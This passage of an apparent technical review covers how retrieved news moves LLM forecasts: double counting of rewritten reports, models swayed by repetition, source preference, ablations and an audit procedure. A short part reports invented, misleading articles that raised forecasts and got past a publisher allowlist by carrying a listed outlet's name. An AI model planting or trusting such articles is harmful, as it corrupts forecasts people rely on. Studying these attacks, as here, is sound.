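Real articles are often neither copies nor fully independent. An outlet may rewrite the agency's report and add a call to the buyer's lawyer. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a standard formula for such cases. If the errors of *k* sources follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the sources are worth

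k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Applying this to the five articles as an approximation, with each still pointing to approval as strongly as the first, gives these forecasts:

| Correlation between errors | Independent reports they are worth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure rewrites) | 1 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 70% |
| 0 (fully independent) | 5 | 96% |

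Even a moderate correlation between articles removes most of the apparent confirmation. This correlation is hard to estimate because no article states how much it shares with the others.

People make the same error, which economists call correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had people make estimates from several pieces of information, which overlapped for one group and were independent for another. They scored neglect on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people with overlapping information and 0.05 among the 47 with independent information. With higher stakes, the median for overlapping information was still 0.65.

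In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero, although individual scores still varied widely. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most participants could do the calculation but approached the moderately complex problem the wrong way. Directing their attention to the independent information the reports were based on had a large effect. This suggests telling a judging model where each report came from, though an experiment on people can't establish that this will work on a model.

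### Whether models count copies as evidence

Schuster and colleagues tested whether repetition could overturn a preference for government sources. They showed 13 models one value from a government agency and a different value from a social media user. Repeating the user's table moved the probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points, and adding an identical table from a different user moved them by 34. Both changes made all the models favour the social media value. Naming both users above a single table moved the probabilities by only 6 points on average, and the models kept favouring the government's value.

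Agreement from a second user is some additional evidence, but a second copy of the same user's table is not. Two users sharing one table had very little effect, so the models were mostly responding to the repeated text.

GroupQA tests paraphrases, which are closer to what a news search returns. Wan and colleagues set single paragraphs against each other, while Naphade gave models growing sets of paragraphs that all opposed the model's original answer. Each set contained either different documents or paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the model changed its answer and, when it did, how many documents that took on average.

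| Model | Changed, different documents | Changed, paraphrases | Documents needed, different | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents changed more answers than paraphrases did when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

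Some of the paraphrases' advantage may come from the materials. GroupQA has fewer than five paragraphs per side for a typical question, so the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer if they continued up to the limit of ten. Three-quarters of the documents were also rated weak in Naphade's labelling. One sample paragraph, supposedly arguing that diamond mining doesn't help local economies, is a bibliography entry. Several rewrites of a clear argument could reasonably persuade more than a set that includes such material. But a rewrite adds no evidence, so it should not change an answer that the original did not change.

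Opposing evidence weakened the effect. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer less often when it started with one paragraph on each side, and additional paraphrases lost their influence sooner than different documents did. In some cases, smaller models still responded more to paraphrases than to different documents.

In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models about invented events, so the answers had to come from the documents. When the documents did not conflict, extra copies or paraphrases did not significantly improve accuracy, while documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedias, improved it by 17 to 47%. A model that failed to find a fact in one document may find it in a differently written one, but a copy gives it little new help. This doesn't contradict the other results, because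 repetition is more dangerous when the model has to choose between rival claims.

Exact copies may also be less of a problem than rewrites. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that most models heavily discount word-for-word repetition. The models Schuster and colleagues tested did not, so developers should test the model they use.

### Tracing reports and merging duplicates

The most direct remedy for repetition is to trace each claim to its origin before the judging model reads it. Credits to news agencies, links, shared quotations and publication times provide clues. Each claim needs to be traced separately because two articles may take the merger price from the same agency but have different sources for the regulator's view.

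A system can't always tell from the text whether two reports share a source. If two outlets each quote "a person familiar with the matter", they may have spoken to the same person or to different people. The system can then make one forecast assuming a shared source and another assuming separate ones, and report both if they differ much.

Once the system has grouped reports by origin, it can merge each group into one record. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured the effect of grouping errors on four small models. Splitting 160 words from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer the source supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Wrongly merging four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer those sources supported by 9 to 32 points. The words and their order stayed the same each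 time. Some of the effect came from the extra headings and labels, since the differences shrank to 1 to 13 points when the layout also stayed the same.

Duplicates are hard to find when writers have changed the wording. In a test with 48 pairs of invented products, text matching missed every group of rewrites in different genres, but embedding comparison found them. However, the researchers had built the texts from templates, which made them easier to group than real news. Two independent reports of the same event may also have similar embeddings, and merging them would discard real confirmation. A merged record should keep any detail that appears in only one version, along with the number of independent origins.

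Instructions are a weaker remedy. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, an instruction can also make a model discount related reports too much.

Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on tables of invented facts.

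### Reducing source preference

Hiding source names reduces a model's reliance on them but also removes useful information. Dai and colleagues advise against it because a model without names may cite unreliable sites more often. In Song and colleagues' searches, hiding the source reduced the advantage of preferred sources by an average of 5.8 percentage points and the disadvantage of avoided ones by 5.9. Most of the effect came from hiding the web address, so removing an outlet's name from the text but leaving its link will achieve little.

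A reasonable compromise is for the system to check each article's address against a list of acceptable outlets, then give the model the text with the source's name hidden. When Lu and Zhang restricted their system to the 2,000 most common publishers, invented articles from obscure ones had no measurable effect on forecasts. The protection failed when the articles carried a listed publisher's name, so the check must use verified addresses instead of labels. If the model needs the names, the system should write each one the same way every time, because models can treat a handle and a full name as different sources.

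Song and colleagues also trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products, and Amazon had the better product in exactly half of them. When two products were equally good, the models chose Amazon 54 to 63% of the time before this training and 50 to 52% afterwards. When Amazon had the better product in 80% of the training choices, the models chose Amazon for about 80% of the pairs of equally good products. Ordinary training data could therefore create a preference in the same way.

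Another method is to supply missing information. Models sometimes assumed that a preferred shop would be cheap when a listing gave no price. When the same suitable price was added to both listings, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. For news, a system could look up a detail that an article omits, such as the date of the regulator's decision, so that the model doesn't guess it from the outlet's reputation. This extension is plausible, but Song and colleagues did not test news.

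When the information isn't available, a prompt can address the model's assumption about the source. Telling the models that a web address had nothing to do with price made almost no difference, but telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap made them choose the preferred one less often, by 7 to 23 points. However, the developer has to know which source the model undervalues, and the prompt replaces one assumption with another that may be just as wrong.

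## Measuring how far retrieved news moves a forecast

A forecast is easier to judge than a model's trust in one shop or newspaper over another, because anyone can check the forecast against the outcome. To measure what retrieved news contributes, researchers have the same model forecast the same questions with and without it and compare the Brier scores. This is called an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one input and holds the rest fixed. So far, retrieval has helped systems that search well and made some small models much less accurate.

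### What a good search adds

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without retrieved news. GPT-4, the main model in their system, scored 0.206 without news and 0.186 with it (lower is better). The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 66.6% to 70.6%. Training the model further on successful forecasts lowered the score by only another 0.007.

The system also did better on questions for which it found at least five relevant articles. This is weaker evidence that retrieval helps, because the human crowd improved even more on the same questions. Questions with a lot of coverage were probably easier for everyone.

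Other early tests found no benefit from news search. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that is regularly updated with new questions about future events. Expert human forecasters clearly beat the best model in the benchmark's first test. Alur and colleagues point out that this model did not search for news, and that adding a search made forecasts less accurate.

Alur and colleagues suspected that the searches caused the problem. They tested two commercial search services on ForecastBench questions, each in two setups. The model wrote three queries and read the results in one setup, and searched as an agent in the other.

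| Search | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Service B, fixed queries | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agent | 0.1182 |
| Service A, fixed queries | 0.1174 |
| Service A, agent | 0.1140 |

The weakest search was barely better than none, while the best lowered the score by about 7%. The agent using service A could also search the company's own news collection, so its result may slightly overstate the service's quality. But with fixed queries, changing the service helped slightly more than replacing service B's fixed queries with an agent did. A developer who finds that retrieval doesn't help should therefore check the search before giving up on news.

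The full AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 on these questions, and the median superforecaster scored 0.1110. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, notes that this test was retrospective, so there is some risk that a search returned the answer.

Alur and colleagues avoided that risk in a smaller live test in August 2025, when they ran the system on prediction markets that were still open. People in these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it (lower is better). Without search, it did worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

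That gap is much larger than the one on ForecastBench, but these 64 markets are a small sample, and they all closed within eleven days of the first forecasts, when the latest news is most valuable. For 1,750 questions still open, the researchers could only compare the forecasts with the market price. The forecasts were typically about 23 percentage points away from it with search and 30 without.

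### Where AI forecasters stand now

The best retrieval systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, ranks a system from Cassi AI first. The accuracy of that system, and of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system follows much the same steps as the 2024 system, but also filters articles for recency.

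The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

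These rankings say little about what the news contributed, because the systems also differ in their models, training and ways of combining forecasts. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench also supplies the market's price. Traders read the news, so the price already contains much of what a search would find. Alur and colleagues separated the two on 76 market questions:

| | No search | Agent search |
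|---|---|---|
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Showing the price to a model without search improved its forecasts about 42% as much as search did. The price by itself scored 0.096, so the model would have scored better by copying the price.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the accuracy of 527 leaderboard entries with that of the market price they were shown, using the standings of 11 August 2026. It found that 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

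The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives an index of 50. By Dominus's calculation, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the market price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. A system given the price can therefore score respectably while learning almost nothing from its articles. To measure what retrieval adds, a developer has to hide the price and run the system with search on and off.

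### Subjects where news helped and where it hurt

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked for differences between subjects. They asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from January through July 2025, with 25 in each of six subjects. Each model answered every question once from memory and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created. The table shows accuracy averaged across the four models.

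| Subject | Right without news | Right with news | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

Altogether, the models gave 382 right answers out of 600 without news and 373 with it. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, as one might expect from a weak search. The researchers searched only with the text of the question, which is even simpler than the fixed searches that barely helped in one of Alur and colleagues' tests.

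The differences between subjects are less certain than they look. With 25 questions, each answer is worth 4 points for a single model, so the drop in entertainment amounts to three or four questions per model. All four models answered the same questions, so a few unusual ones could shift all four scores. This result is too uncertain to justify switching off retrieval for entertainment.

GPT-5 went from 94 right answers to 99 and lost no accuracy in any subject, while the other three models got worse overall. Newer models may be better at ignoring poor excerpts, though a gain of five questions is weak evidence for this.

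Accuracy is the safer measure here because some of the paper's Brier scores can't be right. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, but its listed score is 0.40. The worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, which would require the model to be only 50% sure of every right answer and completely sure of every wrong one. A likely cause is that the prompt asked for a "confidence" and the models sometimes gave the probability of Yes and sometimes their confidence in the answer they had chosen.

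Karkar and Chopra read the models' reasoning and picked out three ways in which news led them wrong:

- **Recency.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6050 on 13 June, a model without news answered No, with a probability of 0.34. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and reaching record highs, it answered Yes at 0.54. The index did not get there.
- **Rumour.** Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first answered No. It switched to Yes after reading headlines from April and May that called a rise to 150% likely. Besides being speculation, a rise *to* 150% would not have been enough.
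- **Changed meaning.** Asked whether MATS applications would open in March, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme and answered Yes. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model switched to No.

These examples show how a model can go wrong but not how often, since the researchers chose them from the failures. The S&P forecast is also a doubtful example of failure, because a model should raise its estimate when retrieved news reports that an index is close to a threshold, and one wrong outcome doesn't make 0.54 a bad forecast. The trucking show example is a plain error that a developer could prevent by putting the question's background into the query.

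### More articles, higher forecasts

Lu and Zhang's September 2026 study has a clearer example of ordinary news harming forecasts. Before testing any invented articles, they ran two small models on 500 resolved ForecastBench questions, with and without genuine news from the weeks before each forecast. Only 15% of the questions resolved Yes. The last column gives the chance that a question that resolved Yes had a higher forecast than one that resolved No. Guessing would score 0.5.

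| Model | News | Brier score | Average forecast | Yes ranked above No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.159 | 0.33 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.250 | 0.49 | 0.722 |
| Hermes 3 8B | No | 0.192 | 0.42 | 0.719 |
| Hermes 3 8B | Yes | 0.226 | 0.48 | 0.750 |

The news contained useful information, because both models got slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But it also raised their forecasts overall, which were already much too high. Answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than either model with or without news.

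This general rise in Qwen's forecasts accounts for about 0.083 of the 0.091 by which its Brier score worsened. Part of any Brier score is the square of the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. That part was (0.33 − 0.15)² = 0.032 without news and (0.49 − 0.15)² = 0.116 with news.

Lu and Zhang also report that the average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 0.20 when the system had none to 0.46 when it had three to five. The 0.20 can't come from the run without retrieval, which averaged 0.33, so it presumably covers the questions for which the search or filter left no articles. This makes the comparison weaker evidence that articles raise forecasts, because an event that nobody writes about may really be less likely than one that gets five articles.

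In a further experiment, the researchers kept the questions fixed and added five model-written articles per question that were supposed to give equal weight to both outcomes. Forecasts rose by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, depending on the system, and all the Brier scores got worse. This suggests that coverage alone pushes these models towards Yes, but the articles may not have been neutral. The one printed in the paper, on whether the digital currency company Tether would become insolvent, describes subpoenas from two regulators and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in the company's reserves, which points towards Yes. Articles written to mislead moved the forecasts considerably further.

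The press prefers to report events over inaction, which would also push forecasts upward because most questions are about whether something will change. Some genuine stories misled Qwen badly, such as a report of a letter of apology from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to Donald Trump.

Both models are small and neither is close to the systems at the top of ForecastBench. Their results show that better articles can coincide with worse forecasts, and that developers should compare the average forecast with the share of events that happen.

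### Betting on the war in Ukraine

The experiments so far measured the effect of having news at all. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of getting news from one group of sources. They collected 111 markets about the war in Ukraine from Polymarket, a prediction market, between January 2025 and January 2026. 65 were about who would control a town or city by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions.

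At about eight dates in the life of each market, models saw the current price and predicted the price up to seven days later. They did so with different amounts of information:

| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| A | A description of the market and its current price |
| B | A, plus a chart of past prices |
| C | A, plus English-language news |
| D | A, plus the chart, English-language news, a map of the war and traders' comments |
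| D-UA | Everything in D, plus Ukrainian military sources |

The English collection held 16,457 articles from 2,217 websites. Western media supplied 89% of the articles, and the collection included no Ukrainian-language analysis. The Ukrainian sources were the army's daily reports of losses, a defence news site, and 16 Telegram channels run by officers, journalists, analysts and others.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini had finished training before the outcomes occurred. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had trained on later data that covered much of what had happened, and it served as a control. The study produced about 93,000 predictions.

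On the territorial markets, the three models' week-ahead predictions overestimated the later market price of Russian capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points in condition A, 3.4 in condition D and 3.2 with the Ukrainian sources. The next table breaks this down by model. Its last four columns compare each model's typical error with the error from assuming the price would stay the same. A negative figure means the model's error was smaller.

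| Model | Bias, A | Bias, D | Bias, D-UA | Error, A | Error, C | Error, D | Error, D-UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 | −5.3% | −1.6% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 | +3.5% | +5.9% | +15.5% | +12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 | +12.9% | +16.9% | +19.4% | +15.5% |

Khandoga and colleagues conclude that English-language news systematically exaggerates Russia's prospects and leads the models to do the same, but the numbers support a weaker claim.

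Condition D contains much more than news, so the rise from 2.0 to 3.4 points can't be attributed to the articles alone. Condition C tests the articles by themselves, but the paper reports only forecast errors for that condition. News alone raised Pro's error by 2.4 percentage points, while the full package raised it by 12. Most of Pro's extra error therefore came from the map, the traders' comments or the combination. The chart probably wasn't the cause, since Pro's error fell slightly when it was given the chart alone.

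#### Were the upward pushes wrong because of the news?

The paper's main evidence that the sources are at fault is that upward pushes from the English material were wrong 64 to 72% of the time, compared with the 50% the researchers would expect by chance. But only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved Yes, so an upward push would usually be wrong whatever caused it.

If markets are correctly priced at 10%, nine in ten will eventually fall to zero and the tenth will rise to 100%. Someone who raised every prediction without any evidence would be wrong about the final direction 90% of the time, even though the prices were unbiased. Over a single week the imbalance is smaller, but small declines still tend to outnumber the rare jumps. A fair test would compare pushes from English news with equally large upward pushes from something irrelevant.

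The same objection applies to the control, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which knew the outcomes. It was wrong on 72% of its upward pushes, about as often as the other models, and Khandoga and colleagues infer that the text must be at fault. But 62 of the same 65 markets ended in No, so we would expect a similar rate whether or not the text was at fault. It is also unsurprising that Flash and Pro beat the no-change assumption if one uses only their downward predictions.

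The diplomatic markets better support the researchers' claim. English material did not make those predictions worse, so having more to read was not enough to confuse the models. Something about the territorial questions mattered, although it could have been how rarely the answer was Yes.

The researchers also counted phrases in the models' reasoning. "If Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times, and "if Ukraine succeeds" never appeared. Some imbalance is expected, because reasoning about a Russian capture will naturally discuss Russian success. The counts also describe the models' wording rather than that of the articles.

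#### How good is the market as a standard?

All the bias figures above measure distance from a later market price, which may also be biased. Khandoga and colleagues found that Polymarket overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points compared with what happened. The models in condition D were 3.4 points above the market price, so if the price was already too high, they were further from the truth than it was. The researchers acknowledge this in one part of the paper, but in another they describe these models as nearly matching the market's error, even though the two figures have different baselines.

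The 3.5-point overestimate is also uncertain. It amounts to about two of the 65 markets, so it would roughly disappear if two more towns had fallen. The researchers' test makes the result look more certain than it is by treating 382 prices as independent, although many come from the same market. Such a bias would not be unusual. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts found that forecasting platforms were accurate overall but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

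Scoring against the price has the advantage of giving hundreds of comparisons, whereas the results, with only three Yes outcomes, are of little use for judging which model is better. Price comparisons are a reasonable way to detect that the forecasts moved, but they are weaker evidence that the forecasts moved away from the truth.

#### What the Ukrainian sources changed

Adding Ukrainian sources removed about 0.2 of the 1.4 points that the English package had added. It reversed more than half of the shift in Flash's forecasts, but only 4% of the shift in Pro's. The typical error also fell in all three models, though none of these improvements was statistically significant (p between 0.10 and 0.37).

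The smaller bias doesn't show that the Ukrainian sources were more accurate. The researchers chose only channels with a Ukrainian perspective, and a source that plays down Russian advances would lower the forecasts even if it were wrong. The average bias can shrink because opposite slants cancel out. On diplomatic questions, where the military channels had little relevant information, adding them increased the error by nearly 6% for Flash and Pro.

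The squared bias also accounts for only 2 to 9% of the models' squared error, and the rest is scatter in both directions. The same calculation gives 46% for Lu and Zhang's Qwen model with news.

The difference may be partly due to whether the models were given the price. Khandoga and colleagues' models were always given it and had to predict only how it would move over a week. The English package changed their forecasts by 1.4 points on average, and by only 0.3 points when they forecast a day ahead. Lu and Zhang's small models had no price in the prompt, and news changed Qwen's forecasts by 16 points. Including a price limits how much poor news coverage can distort a forecast, but also how much good coverage can improve it.

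### Comparing the remedies

In their second version of the Qwen forecaster, Lu and Zhang told the model that "most forecasting questions of this kind resolve NO", that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, and that it should move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, and the average forecast fell from 0.49 to 0.39.

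The prompt doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the second version also had a stricter relevance filter and kept at most five articles instead of ten. The instruction gave the model a large hint, since 85% of the test questions resolved No. On an evenly split set of questions, the same instruction would push the forecasts in the wrong direction. A better prompt would give the actual rate for the type of event, such as one in ten for mergers, and cite its source. The instruction also didn't stop the upward drift. The five supposedly neutral articles raised this version's forecasts by 7 points, compared with under 4 for the original.

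Another remedy is to make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any articles, and take the median. This lowered the score from 0.250 to 0.222. The gain is smaller, but the comparison is cleaner because it didn't involve the new prompt or the stricter filter. The method works because many articles together can no longer push the forecast to near-certainty.

Taking the median of separate forecasts can understate the evidence when articles are independent. Suppose the forecast for a merger is 10% without news, and each of three reports triples the odds. Each report read alone raises the forecast to 25%, so the median of the four forecasts is 25%. That is correct if the three reports rewrite one agency dispatch, but if they are independent, the forecast should be 75%. Separate forecasts also can't connect facts from different articles, such as a loan's expiry date and the date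 of a regulator's decision. The method suits a system that can't tell copies from independent reports, and it requires one extra forecast per article. A system that has already grouped its reports by origin could make one forecast per group, but it would still need to combine the evidence from groups that support each other.

Of these remedies, only adding sources can supply a missing fact. The Ukrainian experiment suggests choosing them by subject, since military channels that may help with a question about a town can hurt a forecast about sanctions. In Alur and colleagues' study, a supervising model that ran more targeted searches scored 0.1125, slightly better than the 0.1140 for a plain average of the ten agents' forecasts. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts and wrote its own without searching scored 0.1168, so the gain seems to have come from the extra searches.

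A developer can also correct the forecasts afterwards. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, so they multiply the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. This improved the score of the ten forecasts' average from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The same correction would be wrong for Lu and Zhang's Qwen model, because many of its forecasts for events that never happened were presumably above 50%, and the formula would raise them further. That model needs a correction that lowers all its forecasts, estimated from past questions of the same kind.

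Each of these remedies should be compared with the same model and prompt without news, and with a constant forecast at the base rate. Lu and Zhang did not run their base-rate prompt without retrieval, so we can't tell from its score of 0.184 whether the articles helped or hurt with that prompt. Both that score and the 0.222 from separate forecasts are still worse than the 0.159 that Qwen scored with the ordinary prompt and no articles.

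## Auditing a whole system

Running a system with and without news shows whether retrieval helps or hurts overall, but not which stage causes the harm. An auditor can find that stage by running the same questions several times, changing one stage each time. The steps below are for an auditor who controls the whole system and is testing yes-or-no forecasts. For written answers, content measures such as PoliFrameQA's can replace the Brier score.

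### Choosing the questions and the standard

The questions should resemble those the system will get in use, and the auditor should choose them before seeing any forecasts. For example, *RAG-Stress* (2026), a test of how document order affects answers, excluded 288 of 788 candidate questions by fixed criteria before running the models, then tested each of the remaining 500 under every condition.

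Questions written after the event can give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a question, generated from later news, that nobody would have asked beforehand: whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one particular block in Detroit. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by starting from calendars and news published before the forecast date. For scheduled statistics, it sets the threshold by a fixed rule. For example, one question is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter.

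The auditor should also write down in advance what would count as a fault. If the standard is correct reasoning from the documents, the main measure is the Brier score, and a useful second one is the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. It also helps to limit how far forecasts may move after changes that should hardly matter. For example, the limit might be 0.02 for the change in the average forecast when each article is replaced with its summary.

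### Freezing the documents

On the live web, pages and rankings change between runs, so a forecast can change even if nobody has touched the system. *LENS* (2026), a study of document search, avoids this problem by having all the systems it compares answer the same questions from byte-identical copies of the documents. Checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, confirm that the copies match.

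Saved copies of the pages a system has read are enough to rerun the filter, the summarizer or the judging model. Testing the queries requires a searchable archive, because a new query may return pages that nobody saved. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources and shows its agents only those published by the simulated date. Wang and colleagues' archive has about 20.1 million captures of news pages, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before 1 July 2026. A keyword search with fixed rules returns the same results whenever an agent repeats a query.

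An archive can also be too small. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that a frozen collection no longer matches the web that agents search in practice. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this. In technology, health and culture, their archive raised the average Brier Index by about 1.7 to 3.5 points, and adding a screened search of the live web increased the gain to between 4.0 and 6.3. The researchers suggest that the decisive pages in these fields are often on company and regulator sites, and that a news archive may lack those pages.

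A developer whose system is already running can do better by saving every page on the day the system reads it and waiting for the questions to resolve. This keeps out anything published later. However, the wait takes weeks or months, and the developer still can't use the saved pages to answer new queries.

### Recording what each stage passes on

The log should cover every stage: the queries, the search results, the pages opened, each article's relevance score, the text of each summary, the judging model's exact prompt, output and citations, and the version of every model.

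With such a log, an auditor can see how the balance of evidence changes at each stage. Suppose the search for a merger question finds 180 articles, half of them favourable to the merger. The filter keeps 60, of which 33 are favourable, and the judging model receives summaries of 15, of which 12 are favourable. The favourable share goes from 50% to 55% to 80%, so the final cut from 60 to 15 deserves a closer look. This could be chance on one question, but the same jump across many questions would be a fault in the ranking. Whoever labels the articles shouldn't know which ones the system kept.

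An auditor can also use the log to find problems behind a correct answer. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) breaks documents into facts made up of a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Spain, capital, Madrid". Two documents conflict if they give different values for the same subject and attribute. In several of its 100 test cases, the system answered correctly although the retrieved text contained a contradiction, so it may give the wrong answer next time.

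The method is useful for finding passages to read, but its count of conflicts is unreliable. It compares values almost letter by letter, so it would count "$2 billion" and "$2,000 million" as a conflict. It might also count an opening bid and a later, higher one as a conflict, though both reports were true when published.

### Changing one stage at a time

The auditor first runs the system as it is, which gives the baseline, and then makes each of these changes separately:

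| Rerun | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | The model forecasts from memory | Retrieval as a whole |
| All documents | The model reads every article collected for the question, in full | All selection and summarizing together |
| Unfiltered | The filter drops nothing | The relevance filter |
| Full text | The model reads the selected articles instead of their summaries | Summarizing |
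| Names hidden | The auditor removes outlets' names and web addresses | Source preference |
| Opposite query | The system searches for the opposite outcome | The queries |
| Placebo | The auditor adds neutral articles | The effect of coverage itself |

"All documents" means everything found by a deliberately wide search, using many wordings and more than one search service, so it excludes whatever that search missed. In test collections such as BrowseComp-Plus, which *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes, people have also verified which documents support each answer. An auditor can do the same for a few dozen questions.

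Switching off the filter in Halawi and colleagues' system may have no effect simply because the system passes on only the fifteen most relevant summaries. If at least fifteen articles pass the filter, the same fifteen rank highest without it. The auditor could instead draw fifteen articles at random from everything the search found, which tests the filter and the ranking together and keeps the amount of text about the same.

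If an agent searches again in every rerun, it may take a different path for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Auditors testing summaries or source names should therefore replay the documents from the baseline run. They should let the agent search freely only when testing the search itself.

Changing one stage at a time can miss faults that overlap. Suppose the search never finds the table showing that one such merger in ten succeeds, and the filter would drop the table anyway. Improving only the search or removing only the filter doesn't change the forecast. The "all documents" rerun reveals the problem, because the table reaches the model and the forecast falls. If that rerun moves the forecasts a lot and the single changes don't, the auditor should try the changes in pairs.

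Wang and colleagues' benchmark is a good example of such a comparison, although it varies only the search. Eight models answered 287 questions without documents, with the archive, with screened web search and with both. Retrieval improved every model in every setting. Using both sources moved the models' average Brier score from worse than 0.25 to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. On another 76 questions, the average score was worse than 0.25 with and without retrieval.

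Models that read more pages tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.83). Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without documents, read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points on the Brier Index. A developer might blame the search for this small gain without checking the log, which shows that the model hardly opened any pages.

### Random variation and sample size

Forecasts vary between identical runs, and Alur and colleagues found that this variation affected even scores averaged over 1,610 questions. The auditor should therefore run the unchanged system at least twice before testing any change. In their study, most of the improvement from extra runs came from the first five.

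Suppose full articles raise the forecast by 0.05 on average compared with summaries, and the shifts on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 200 questions it is 0.20/√200 = 0.014, and the 95% interval is

0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.014, or 0.022 to 0.078.

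With 50 questions, the interval is −0.005 to 0.105, so the same average shift could be chance. The table adds three other designs.

| Design | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run per version | 0.022 to 0.078 |
| 50 questions, one run per version | −0.005 to 0.105 |
| 50 questions, five runs per version | 0.007 to 0.093 |
| 40 events, each at five dates | 0.002 to 0.098 |
| 200 questions for one version, 200 others for the other | −0.009 to 0.109 |

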